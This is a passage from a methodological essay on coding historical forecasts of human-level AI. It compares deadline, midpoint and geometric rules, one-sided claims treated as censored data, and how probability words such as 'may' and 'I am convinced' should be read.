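Under the deadline rule, "this century" gives a predicted date of 2100 whenever the statement was made. The lead time therefore depends on the year of the statement, and falls from 99 years for one made in 2001 to ten for one made in 2090. "Within twenty years", by contrast, always allows twenty years.

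Under the midpoint rule, the date depends on when the phrase was said. "This century" becomes 2055 if said in 2010 and 2063 if said in 2026. Someone who repeated the same sentence every January would appear to postpone AI by six months a year.

The year of the statement therefore matters more than it seems to, and secondary sources can obscure it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers predicts only that artificial general intelligence will arrive within this century. A coder who dated the prediction to 2018 would get 2059 by the midpoint rule, but the right answer is one year earlier for every two years that Chalmers's own statement predates the review.

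Good's 1965 phrase "within the twentieth century" gives 2000 by the deadline rule, which is the date in *Timeline of AI timelines*, and 1982 by the midpoint rule. These can be compared with more definite dates he gave before and after. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for much the same development, and in 1970 he put an ultraintelligent machine at about 1994. If his expectations moved steadily between those years, his estimate in 1965 would have been about 1984. The midpoint date is two years earlier than this, and the deadline date is sixteen years later. One man's forecasts are weak evidence, but they suggest that "this century" can be a poor guide to when a speaker expects something to happen.

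Other phrases don't specify a length of time. Simon's "in a visible future", from 1957, is close to "foreseeable future". Based partly on Simon's other forecasts in the same talk, Muehlhauser thinks it sounds as if Simon expected highly general systems in the next few decades. That is a sensible reading of Simon's mood, but to get a year from it, the coder must supply their own number for "a few decades". Choosing thirty years, for example, gives 1987.

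Armstrong's rule should prevent this, because he used only dates that were actually predicted or the midpoints of ranges. Read strictly, the rule also excludes Minsky's "within a generation", which names no date, though people at least roughly agree on how long a generation is. The year for "visible future" should stay blank because the phrase has no such agreed length.

Leaving the year blank for such statements excludes sceptics as well as optimists. In 1963 Shannon, one of the most respected people in the field, considered what would happen if machines became smarter than people and started to take over. His opinion was serious but gave no year. He thought that "this bridge is a long way in the future", if anyone ever had to cross it. Muehlhauser's impression is that Shannon did not find human-level AI plausible in the next few decades.

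### "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years"

Armstrong judged such phrases case by case instead of applying either rule to every "within". He named "within thirty years" and "during this century" as problematic, asking, "Is that a range or an end-date?" If he decided it was a range, he took the midpoint. A forecast made in 2000 of AI "within thirty years" could therefore appear in his column as 2015 or 2030, and a reader could not predict which from his published criteria.

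Grace and Christiano objected to the results this can produce. A coder who treats "in about 100 years" as a point and "within about 100 years" as a range will date the two forecasts 50 years apart. The AI Impacts account of their dataset points out that people who use these phrases to say when AI will come probably do not mean dates that far apart.

Their own measure avoids the problem. A 2012 prediction of AI "in about 100 years" has a minPY and a maxIY of 2112. A prediction from the same year of AI "within about 100 years" also has a minPY of 2112, but its maxIY is left blank because the speaker has not said that AI is unlikely before then.

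But the minPY can be far too late, as Grace and Christiano admit. In their example, somebody says that AI will "obviously exist before 3000AD". The minPY would be 3000, though the speaker surely thinks AI is more likely than not to arrive long before then. A smaller error of the same kind occurs when an interviewer chooses the year. If a person who expects AI by 2020 is asked whether it will exist by 2060, they will say yes, and their minPY will be 2060. The midpoint rule doesn't fix the first example, since the midpoint between 2012 and 3000 is 2506.

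Who is right about "within" depends partly on how people understand such words. Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) tested similar words in *Natural language of uncertainty*. They studied numeric hedges, such as "about" and "at least", which loosen or limit a number. They collected statements of fact, mostly from a trivia website, and replaced the hedges and numbers at random. They then paid online workers, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to give the smallest and largest values that each phrase allowed. For example, one statement said that "roughly 25%" of Canadians are Protestant, and another said "no more than 25%". After removing blanks and likely typing errors, the researchers had 6,038 ranges for 16 hedges, counting the absence of a hedge as one.

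"Within" was not on the list. The closest hedges were "at most" and "no more than", which also set an upper limit. Ferson and colleagues fitted a formula for each hedge that predicts the width of the range from the size and roundness of the number. The table applies the formulas for "about" and "no more than" to 20 and 100. The ranges for "about" are centred on the number and those for "no more than" end at it, an assumption that broadly matches how readers treated hedges of each kind.

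| Phrase | Typical width | Approximate range | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 19 | 91 to 109 | 100 |
| no more than 100 | 16 | 84 to 100 | 92 |
| about 20 | 4 | 18 to 22 | 20 |
| no more than 20 | 4 | 16 to 20 | 18 |

If "within" works like "no more than", the two statements about 100 years are about 8 years apart, not 50. Simon's "within twenty years" would centre on 1978, much closer to the deadline rule's 1980 than to the midpoint rule's 1970. The midpoint rule treats "at most 100" as anything from 0 to 100, but the readers in Ferson and colleagues' experiment did not interpret the phrase that way. Ferson and colleagues do include that definition in an artificial scheme, which they sketch before the experiment to show what assigning meanings by decree would look like.

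This is good support for Grace and Christiano, with some reservations. The statements were about established facts, and a reader can assume that whoever wrote "no more than 25%" knew the figure was close to 25%, but nobody knows the true date of human-level AI. Readers also differed so much that one person's range for "about 100" could easily be 5 or 70 wide instead of the 19 given by the formula. On the other hand, the kind of unit made no significant difference for any hedge, so there's no sign that people treat years differently from dollars or metres.

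There is also a reason to expect the result to apply to forecasts. A speaker who says "within a hundred years" would probably have said "within fifty" if fifty had seemed safe, so the choice of a hundred suggests doubt about the shorter period. Some speakers do pad their deadlines to be safe. The forecast for the year 3000 is an extreme case, but the word "obviously" shows that its deadline was padded.

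The argument is much weaker for "this century", because the speaker did not choose the length. In 1965, 35 years of the century remained, and Good would have made a very different claim by naming the next one. Forecasts that refer to a lifetime are similar, since the speaker's age determines how long is left. The midpoint of the period is a reasonable guess at the median for these phrases, as Good's other forecasts suggest, while the deadline is a better guess for "within" followed by a number.

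Armstrong was therefore right that these phrases need different treatment. Ferson and colleagues mention the linguist Jerrold Sadock, who found the effects of context so troublesome that he doubted whether anyone could reduce such language to rules. Still, a coder can write down most of the distinctions in advance: the deadline for a stated number of years, the midpoint for a century or a lifetime, and a blank for the visible future. The coder then needs judgement only where the surrounding text suggests a different reading, and can record the reason. Similarly, Ferson and colleagues found that some readers took "nearly" as a limit and others as a rough value, and they suggest that software that extracts numbers from text could flag sentences containing it as ambiguous. Sentences containing "within" should be flagged for the same reason.

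### Round numbers

Simon's twenty years, Turing's fifty and the hundred in Good's condition are all round numbers, and people take round numbers to be less exact. The formula from Ferson and colleagues gives a typical width of about 2 for "about 19" and more than 4 for "about 20". The jump is larger at a hundred, from about 4 for "about 99" to 19 for "about 100". A last non-zero digit of five also widens the range slightly.

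When a number had no hedge, 94% of the ranges in the experiment contained a single value, as if the writer had meant exactly that number. Coders are likely to make the same mistake by recording "in fifty years", said in 2010, as 2060. In the spreadsheet, that date looks as precise as one calculated from trends in computer hardware. A column for the original phrase lets readers see the difference.

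Surveys can also impose round numbers. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists grouped their answers using cutoffs of 20 and 50 years. The 27% who expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years may have meant anything from 5 to 20 years.

Round numbers matter most for the claim that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still describes this as a persistent bias among experts. The conversion rule determines which phrases fall in that range. Under the deadline rule, "within twenty years" is inside it and "within fifty years" is far outside. Under the midpoint rule, their lead times are 10 and 25 years, so only "within fifty years" is inside. Minsky's lifetime is also inside under the midpoint rule,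 which shortens it from 46 years to 23. His "within a generation" is inside under the deadline rule if a generation lasts 25 years, and under the midpoint rule if it lasts 30.

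## Ranges, margins of error and one-sided claims

Some speakers give a range instead of a single number. A 1977 article that Muehlhauser found quotes John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, as saying that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and that "it'll take five to 500 years".

Armstrong's rule for a range is to take the midpoint and round down. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years from 1977 runs from 1982 to 2477, so the rule gives 2229. This is the arithmetic midpoint, which is the same number of years from both ends. The geometric midpoint is the same factor from both ends, and a coder finds it by multiplying the two numbers of years and taking the square root. The square root of 5 times 500 is 50, so the date is 50 years after 1977, or 2027.

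The arithmetic and geometric middles are 202 years apart because the arithmetic one depends almost entirely on the upper end of the range. If McCarthy had said "five to 1,000 years", the arithmetic middle would have moved by 250 years, to 2479, and the geometric one by 20, to 2047. It is very unlikely that he chose 500 years over 1,000 because he thought it more accurate. Yet in a list of 95 records, entering 2229 instead of 2027 for McCarthy raises the average date by about two years.

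McCarthy's remark also exists in several versions. Muehlhauser quotes three of them, and the fourth is from a set of slides by McCarthy (2004).

| Year | Range | Milestone | Arithmetic middle | Geometric middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | five to 500 years | AI, after conceptual breakthroughs | 2229 | 2027 |
| 1978 | five to 500 years | domestic robots | 2230 | 2028 |
| 1981, quoted by Minsky | four to 400 years | a "truly intelligent machine" | 2183 | 2021 |
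| 2004 | "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." | human-level AI | 2256 | 2054 |

McCarthy's ranges of "five to 500" years in 1977 and "four to 400" in 1981 surely express the same opinion, but the arithmetic midpoint of the 1981 range gives a date 46 years earlier than that of the 1977 range. The geometric midpoint moves by only six years. The 1978 version is about a robot that does housework, which need not think as well as a person, so it needs its own milestone. The start year is also uncertain, because Muehlhauser found no version from before 1977, but McCarthy was giving the same range by the end of 1972. Counting from 1972 would move both midpoints five years earlier.

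In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Brad Darrach had made up the "three to eight years" in *Life*, and that his own view at the time had been McCarthy's range of four to 400 years. The arithmetic middle of Darrach's range is 1975. The range Minsky recalled gives 2172, or 2010 with the geometric middle. Muehlhauser points out that Minsky may not have remembered his 1970 views accurately.

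### Good's two margins

I. J. Good gave central guesses with margins of error, first as a factor and later as a number of years. Good (1959) thought that deciding how much to spend on artificial brains required guessing the probability of various degrees of success. His guess of "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" runs from 1972 to 1989. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he expected an ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004.

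| Statement | Years ahead | Good's central date | Arithmetic middle | Geometric middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 13⅓ to 30 | 1979 | 1980 | 1979 |
| 1970 | 14 to 34 | 1994 | 1994 | 1991 |

The geometric middle recovers the date Good gave in 1959, because he set those margins by multiplying and dividing his central guess by the same number. The arithmetic middle recovers the date he gave in 1970, because he set those margins by adding and subtracting the same number of years. A coder who has the full sentence should enter the date Good gave and needs neither middle. But someone who has only "between 1972 and 1989" from a secondary source can't tell which kind of margin Good used.

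He was used to expressing uncertainty as a factor. In 1962, when he guessed that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978, he put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The arithmetic midpoint of that range, $50 million to $5 billion, is about $2.5 billion, which is five times his central figure.

Good's uncertainty hardly changed between 1959 and 1970, although he expressed it in different notation. The longest wait he allowed was 2.25 times the shortest in 1959 and 2.4 times the shortest in 1970. But his range became symmetric. It extended about seven years before his estimate and ten years after it in 1959, and ten years in each direction in 1970.

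Good also didn't say how confident he was that the date would fall inside either margin. A scientist who writes "± 10" may mean one standard deviation or a 95% range. For a bell-shaped distribution, the first leaves about a 16% chance of a date after 2004, and the second leaves only 2.5%. The difference matters little for a column of single dates, because the central date is 1994 in both cases, but it matters for judging how wrong Good was when 2004 passed.

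The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) mentions only an argument for an ultra-intelligent machine "within a few decades", so a coder working from abstracts would miss the margin of error.

### When a middle is defensible

Whether a middle finds the speaker's median date, which is what Armstrong wanted, depends on how the speaker would spread probability over the range.

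If a speaker is certain that AI will arrive between *a* and *b* years from now, and all years in that range are equally likely, the chance of arrival within *t* years is (*t* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*). This reaches one half at the arithmetic middle, (*a* + *b*) / 2, as it does for any distribution that is symmetrical about the middle, such as a bell curve. The arithmetic middle suits a speaker who has a particular date in mind and thinks that events could bring it forward or delay it by about the same amount.

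If periods whose end and start dates have the same ratio are equally likely, so that arrival in five to 50 years is as probable as arrival in 50 to 500, the chance of arrival within *t* years is ln(*t*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), where *a* and *b* are the ends of the range in years and ln is the natural logarithm. The chance reaches one half at √(*a* × *b*), the geometric mean. This assumption suits a speaker who doesn't know whether the problem will take years, decades or centuries.

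The two assumptions give McCarthy very different opinions.

| Chance of AI within | If all years are equally likely | If all equal factors are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 9% | 50% |
| 100 years | 19% | 65% |
| 252 years | 50% | 85% |

Someone who thought AI had only a 9% chance of arriving within 50 years would not naturally say "five to 500 years", because the "five" would be an odd thing to mention. The geometric reading is therefore better for McCarthy, and probably for most speakers whose two numbers differ by a factor of ten or more.

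The choice between the arithmetic and geometric middle matters little for narrow ranges. When the far end is twice the near end, the arithmetic middle is only 6% further away than the geometric one. The difference is 25% when the far end is four times the near end, and 74% when it is ten times. In McCarthy's range, where the far end is a hundred times the near end, the arithmetic middle is five times as far away as the geometric one. A codebook could allow the arithmetic middle up to a ratio of about four and require a note for anything wider.

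The geometric middle has practical drawbacks. It depends on when the speaker made the statement, even if the range is in calendar years. "Between 2030 and 2060" has an arithmetic middle of 2045 whenever somebody says it, but its geometric middle is 2041 if the speaker said it in 2010 and 2038 if the speaker said it in 2025. The geometric middle also fails for a range that begins now. If "within thirty years" means zero to thirty, the geometric middle is the square root of zero times thirty, which is zero, and the coder would have to record that AI had already arrived.

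The arithmetic and geometric middles of a range can both be far from the date the writer had in mind. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider wrote that an Air Force study group's date of 1980 left about five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Counted from 1965, that range runs from 1975 to 2465, with an arithmetic middle of 2220 and a geometric middle of 2035. Licklider's working figure was the study group's 1980, which a coder could not have calculated from the range alone.

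We can't work out a forecaster's median from a range without a stated probability. Imagine three people who all say "between 2030 and 2090". The first is certain that AI will arrive in that range and thinks every year in it is equally likely, so her median is 2060. The second thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will arrive by 2035, and extends his range to 2090 in case the current approach fails. If he spreads the 60% evenly over the first five years, his median is 2034. The third thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will come after 2090 or never, and gave the range as the period worth planning for. If she spreads the other 60% evenly over the range, her median is 2080.

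McCarthy may not have had a median. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum of May 1973, he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a programme "with a substantial probability of producing high intelligence in a specific time". He compared the difficulty to that of making an artificial animal from DNA, with specified properties and the ability to breed true.

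His repetition of the range in 2004 supports this reading. If in 1977 he had spread his probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from five to 500 years, then after 27 years without success his even-odds date would have been about 2093. Restarting the range from 2004 puts it at 2054. He might have become more hopeful, but his slides give little sign of it. They say that human-level AI most likely needs "fundamental new ideas". The simpler explanation is that "five to 500 years" was his way of saying that nobody knew.

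Muehlhauser thinks McCarthy could count as an early sceptic, depending on when McCarthy began to use the phrase and how he distributed probability across "that vast range". But Muehlhauser guesses that in the earliest years McCarthy was about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. The best record for McCarthy includes both ends of the range and leaves the median blank. An analyst who needs a single year can then calculate a midpoint and state which kind it is.

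### Two limits instead of one date

AI Impacts partly did this by using two dates. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year when AI is more likely than not to exist, and the maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year when it is less likely than not to exist.

A prediction that AI will arrive "in about 2045" gets 2045 for both minPY and maxIY. The statement "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gets a maxIY of 2050 and no minPY. The speaker may also think AI is unlikely in 2065, or impossible, but did not say so. AI Impacts stresses that the two dates describe what the statement implies and may not be the earliest and latest years at which the speaker holds the belief.

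The names are confusing because they sound like the ends of a range with the minimum first. In fact the speaker's median can be no earlier than the maxIY and no later than the minPY:

maxIY ≤ median ≤ minPY.

Even AI Impacts has mixed up the two terms. The caption to a chart by Grace swaps their definitions, so anyone using the data should follow the definitions on the dataset's own page.

AI Impacts gives no example of a range, but its definitions suggest how to code one. McCarthy's statement implies that AI was unlikely before 1982 and likely by 2477, so his maxIY is 1982 and his minPY is 2477. These dates accurately record a very vague claim, but averaging the minPY column alone would be a mistake because 2477 is even later than the year Armstrong's rule produces.

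A forecast that AI will "obviously" exist before 3000 AD causes the same problem, and so does a question about a fixed year. Suppose an interviewer asks 40 people whether AI will exist by 2060, and 30 say yes. The dataset then gains 30 minPYs of 2060 and ten maxIYs of 2060. A curve drawn from the minPYs shows nobody expecting AI by 2059 and everybody expecting it by 2060. The interviews show only that 75% expected it by 2060, and many of the 30 may have had 2030 or 2040 in mind. AI Impacts therefore warns that the true curve lies to the left of the one it draws, at earlier dates.

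That warning holds only for people who have a minPY, not for the whole group of speakers, because the minPY curve leaves out anyone who set only a lower limit, such as the ten people in the example who said no. Late dates shift the curve to the right and the missing sceptics shift it to the left, so the net error could be in either direction.

This affects one of AI Impacts' own comparisons, which found that surveys tend to give median dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts noted that survey answers are often true medians, while the minPYs from statements may be too late. That would make the real gap larger than a decade, but the statements also exclude sceptics who gave only a maxIY, which would make it smaller. It is hard to say which effect is stronger without knowing how many such sceptics each group contains.

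### One-sided claims as censored observations

Statisticians have long dealt with data of this kind. They call an observation censored when they know limits on a value but not the value itself. In a medical trial, some patients are still alive when the study ends, so the researchers know only that those patients survived past that point. If a scan finds a tumour that was absent a year earlier, the doctor knows only that it appeared sometime between the two scans.

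For predictions, the unknown value is the speaker's median date. "Not before 2050" sets a lower limit, "before 3000" sets an upper limit, and "between 2030 and 2090" sets both, assuming the speaker thinks AI is more likely than not by 2090. "About 2045" isn't censored if the coder ignores the "about". Someone who says that AI is impossible can be coded as having a median later than any date. That answer can't be averaged with the others, but it can be included in a count of how many people expect AI by 2045.

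An analyst who ignores censoring can misread the 1972 survey of computer scientists. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* reports its median as fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years in almost all later surveys. But respondents seem to have had only five options, and AI Impacts suggests that a number of them might otherwise have said thirty-five. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% answered 20 years or less and 32% between 20 and 50 years, so the median lies between 20 and 50 years. The limited options could therefore account for the whole difference from later surveys.

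One speaker said in 2000 that AI would arrive "within 30 years". Others said "about 2045", "not before 2050" and, in 2012, "before 3000". How many of these four speakers expected AI by 2045?

| Statement | Earliest possible median | Latest possible median | Expected AI by 2045? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "within 30 years" (2000) | 2000 | 2030 | yes |
| "about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | yes |
| "not before 2050" | 2050 | none | no |
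| "before 3000" (2012) | 2012 | 3000 | unknown |

Two certainly did, one did not, and one might have, so the share is between 2/4 and 3/4. The same count works for any year. For 2035 the share is between 1/4 and 2/4, and for 2060 it is between 2/4 and 4/4, because the person who said "not before 2050" might have meant 2055.

Anyone can calculate these limits in a spreadsheet from AI Impacts' two columns. The lower limit is the number of minPYs at or before the chosen year, divided by the number of all speakers, including those with no minPY. For the upper limit, the analyst fills each blank maxIY with the year of the statement, then counts the maxIYs in the same way. The method requires no assumption about where in a range the speaker's median falls.

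A column of single dates hides the uncertainty in the original statements. Armstrong judged upper limits such as "within thirty years" case by case, and his published rules don't cover lower limits such as "not before 2050". But Armstrong and Sotala state that every year he chose was either a date the speaker gave or the midpoint of a range. "Not before 2050" would then become 2050, which treats the earliest date a sceptic would accept as the sceptic's best guess. "Before 3000" would become 3000, or 2506 if he read it as a range starting in 2012. With "within 30 years" coded as 2030, the average of the four is 2281 under the first reading and 2157 under the second. The difference comes entirely from "before 3000", the least informative of the four statements.

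### Turnbull's estimator and what it assumes

An analyst who wants one figure instead of two limits can use a method that the statistician Bruce Turnbull published in 1976. It finds the distribution of medians that makes the recorded statements most probable, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape.

The method first finds the periods where the statements overlap most. In the example, these are 2012 to 2030, the single year 2045, and 2050 to 3000. Each speaker has one vote. The first three speakers' statements each fit only one period, so that period gets the speaker's whole vote. The "before 3000" statement fits all three, so the method splits that speaker's vote according to how popular each period currently seems.

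The analyst can start with any guess about popularity that gives every period more than zero. If the guess is 50% for the earliest period and 25% for each of the others, the split vote adds a half to the earliest period and a quarter to each of the others, for totals of 1.5, 1.25 and 1.25. Dividing by four speakers gives new shares of 37.5%, 31.25% and 31.25%. The analyst then splits the vote again using the new shares, which gives 34.4%, 32.8% and 32.8%, and repeats this until the shares settle at one third each.

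The estimated share expecting AI by 2045 is therefore 2/3, which falls between the limits of 2/4 and 3/4 and equals the share among the first three speakers alone. "Before 3000" is compatible with everything those three said, so the method in effect assumes that the speaker who said it resembles them. The estimate also puts a third of the medians between 2050 and 3000, but it doesn't show where in that range they fall.

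The minPY column also gives 2/3 here, since two of its three dates fall by 2045, but the agreement is a coincidence. If two more people say "not before 2050", neither has a minPY, so the share in that column remains 2/3. The limits drop to 2/6 and 3/6, and Turnbull's estimate to 2/5, because those methods include the sceptics.

The estimator assumes that the limits in a statement give no information about the speaker's median except that it lies between them, which is doubtful for public predictions. This assumption is often reasonable in a medical trial, because the study ends at the same time for everyone, regardless of any patient's health. It would also be reasonable for the 40 people in the interview example, because the interviewer picked 2060 without knowing what any of them believed. Interviews with a fixed question distort the minPY curve badly, but they are the easiest kind of one-sided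 claim to analyse as censored data. If the interviewer asked a random half of the people about 2040 and the other half about 2060, the answers would give fair estimates for both years.

People who volunteer a prediction choose its limits partly based on what they believe. Someone who says "within 30 years" probably thinks 15 years is too short to promise. Someone who says "not before 2050" may be answering an optimist who named 2050, while privately expecting AI to take centuries. Someone who says AI will "obviously" exist before 3000 is unlikely to have a median of 2900, although the estimator allows it.

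The example shows the direction of the error. Turnbull's method gives the "before 3000" speaker a one-in-three chance of a median after 2050. If "obviously" means the speaker expected AI within a few decades, the true share for 2045 is closer to 3/4 than to 2/3. The doubts about the other statements don't affect the 2045 share, because every possible median for "within 30 years" is before 2045 and every possible median for "not before 2050" is after it.

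Neither Armstrong and Sotala nor AI Impacts analysed their records as censored data. AI Impacts' dataset already has the columns needed for such an analysis, so an analyst could do it without going back to the sources. The speakers in the dataset mostly chose their own words, so the lower and upper limits deserve more trust than Turnbull's single figure, even when the limits are far apart.

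## Probability words and conditions

A prediction that AI will exist "before 3000" puts an upper limit on the speaker's median only if the speaker thinks AI is more likely than not to exist by then. Few speakers said how likely they thought their dates were. If a speaker gave a year a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. The procedure that Armstrong and Sotala describe doesn't cover a year given a 20% or 90% chance, or one accompanied only by "may" or "I am convinced". AI Impacts defines minPY by "more likely than not" and maxIY by "less likely than not", but says most people "didn't explicitly use such language", so Grace and Christiano interpreted the statements as closely as they could.

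### Why "may" does not mean 50%

Minsky's 1961 remark that machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime is compatible with a chance of 80%, 30% or 5%. He could evidently call something possible while thinking it improbable. In a panel discussion the same year, which Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky considered whether the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. "Although I doubt it," he said, "it still remains possible to me."

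Minsky introduced the remark about our lifetime by saying he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of the work, which may mean he thought the chance was good. But "eventual" gives no date, and in the sentence that does give one, he used the weaker "may". It would also be wrong to treat "may" as a sign of doubt and enter a maxIY, since people sometimes use the word out of modesty. Both of AI Impacts' columns should stay blank for this statement.

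Intelligence analysts had the same problem with probability words in 1951. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

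Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They began with 11 phrases and tried to attach a number to each, but decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence. They started again from five numbers:

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| probable | 75% | 12 points |
| chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| probably not | 30% | 10 points |
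| almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent accepted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". He put "may", "might" and "could" under "possible". He gave "possible" no number because he reserved it for events whose odds the writer can't estimate. In a race with ten horses, he wrote, it is possible for any of them to win, "even the one with three legs". He admitted that people also use "possible" for a low probability, below 40, 30 or 20%. Neither sense supports recording a "possible" statement as 50%.

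Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted the table, and one complained that it gave language "a bogus precision". The complaint applies more to old forecasts than to new intelligence reports, because Minsky never agreed to use Kent's definitions. A codebook can still adopt a table like this so that two coders enter the same number for the same word, though that number may not match what the speaker believed. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), an experiment with 924 people on ways of presenting such tables, notes that readers often ignore them, so writing the number next to the word in each record is safer.

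### How far readers disagree

Some words are easier to code than others. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put numbers on 41 words and phrases. They rated "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. A coder therefore can't get a value for a sceptic's phrase by subtracting the value of the optimist's opposite phrase from 100%, which would give 21% here.

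A much larger test is epidemiologist Adam Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. Each person gave a probability from 0 to 100% for 19 phrases, in random order, and judged which phrase in each of ten pairs conveyed the higher probability. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that the quiz produced over 150,000 judgements. Before the analysis, Kucharski removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, to catch people who had misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". He says this doesn't affect phrases that people interpret in very different ways, and gives the example of "might happen", which is close to Minsky's "may".

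The quiz takers were volunteers who judged the phrases without surrounding text. A coder with the whole passage should do better, although Kent's colleagues had worked on the full text of the estimate and still differed by 60 percentage points.

Even "likely" has no fixed probability. USC Viterbi's news item *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a chance of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. If AI is forecast as "likely within twenty years" and the probability is spread evenly over the period, the median is 12.5 years away at 80% and about 15.4 years away at 65%. That error of about three years is tolerable, but the difference between "may" and "I am convinced" is more serious because it determines whether the statement limits the median at all.

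| Statement | Confidence words | What they imply about the median |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1961 | "may" | nothing |
| Good, 1962 | "my guess" | near 1978, if he was guessing a median |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not" | no later than 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | "I am convinced" | no later than 1997, if a generation is 30 years |

"I am convinced" isn't in Kent's table, but it is surely at least as strong as "we believe". If arrival is equally likely in each of the thirty years, Minsky's median is 1987 at Kent's 75% and 1983 at Kent's 93%.

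Good's "more probable than not" is the only one of the four that matches AI Impacts' definition of a minPY. The *I. J. Good* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, the online catalogue that includes AGIRecord, gives 2000 as the predicted arrival and marks the forecast incorrect because the century ended without such a machine. But if Good meant 55%, he gave a 45% chance to what happened, so this single miss is weak evidence against his forecast.

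### A best guess may not be a median

In 1962, Good introduced his date with "For what it is worth, my guess". A single best guess could be the speaker's median or mode, the year the speaker thinks most likely. The two are the same if the distribution is symmetrical and has one peak. Forecasts of AI usually shouldn't be symmetrical, because AI could arrive a century late but can't arrive before the forecast.

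Suppose a forecaster's median is 20 years away and her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of three. She then sees about a two-in-three chance that AI will arrive between 7 and 60 years from now. For a distribution of this shape,

mode = median × e^(−σ²),

where σ is the natural logarithm of the factor. Her most likely year is only 6 years away. She gives AI a chance of about 3% in that year and 14% by the end of it, so a coder who recorded it as her median would be 14 years too early.

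With the factor of 1.5 that Good used in 1959, the mode is 17 years away and the error is only three years. Confusing the mode with the median therefore matters most for the least certain speakers. Good may have avoided the problem, because he tended to think in factors, and this curve peaks at the median on a logarithmic scale.

### Kinds of condition

Some speakers added an "if" or an "unless". Armstrong and Sotala accept such conditional statements as predictions, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls them "valid, narrower, predictions". A model that depends on an assumption doesn't apply to futures where the assumption fails, but its narrower claim is more likely to be true.

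Many conditions concern an *outside event*, such as the absence of war or continued funding. Speakers often leave these unstated. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that Moore's law, the trend towards ever more transistors on a chip, mainly depended on a market economy and "the absence of major catastrophes". Anyone who derives a date for AI from that trend relies on the same two conditions. An outside event can also make AI arrive sooner. In 1963 Claude Shannon expected few spectacular results from simulated nerve networks in the next decade or two, unless there was "a genuine break-through" in neurophysiology.

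Other conditions concern a *resource*. Minsky qualified his remark about the IBM 704 with "just provided it had a larger memory". In 1977 McCarthy wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. As Minsky recalled it, McCarthy's range of four to 400 years applied "if we worked really hard". Turing forecast that computers would have a billion bits of memory in about fifty years, so the coder can treat that capacity as part of his forecast and doesn't have to ask how likely he thought it was.

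The rules of a contest can also be a condition. Herbert Simon addressed the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, and he and Allen Newell published the talk in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The paper made four forecasts for the next ten years. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". Only the chess forecast had an explicit condition, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

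That condition means that a computer good enough to win the title but barred from competing doesn't count against the forecast, which would otherwise require a computer to hold the title. Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* quotes the condition but has no field for it, and says that a computer took the world title in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that year, but the title was not at stake. The entry tacitly replaces holding the title with being able to beat the champion. This is a sensible reading of the condition, but the coded fields don't show it.

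Neither the condition nor the exact deadline affects whether the forecast succeeded, because the strongest programs of 1968 were well below master level, according to the same entry. Sources disagree about the deadline, which is 1967 if counted from the talk and 1968 if counted from publication, as in the catalogue. A recollection in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the condition but dates the talk to 1956, which makes the deadline 1966.

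Finally, the condition can be *success itself*. Good's 1959 estimate of 20 years applied only if somebody built the artificial brain within 100 years. This condition separates whether AI will arrive from when, but does not specify what would make the project succeed.

### Four ways to treat a condition

Let *q* be the speaker's probability that the condition holds. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance of AI within *t* years if it holds, and *G*(*t*) the chance if it fails. The overall chance of AI within *t* years is

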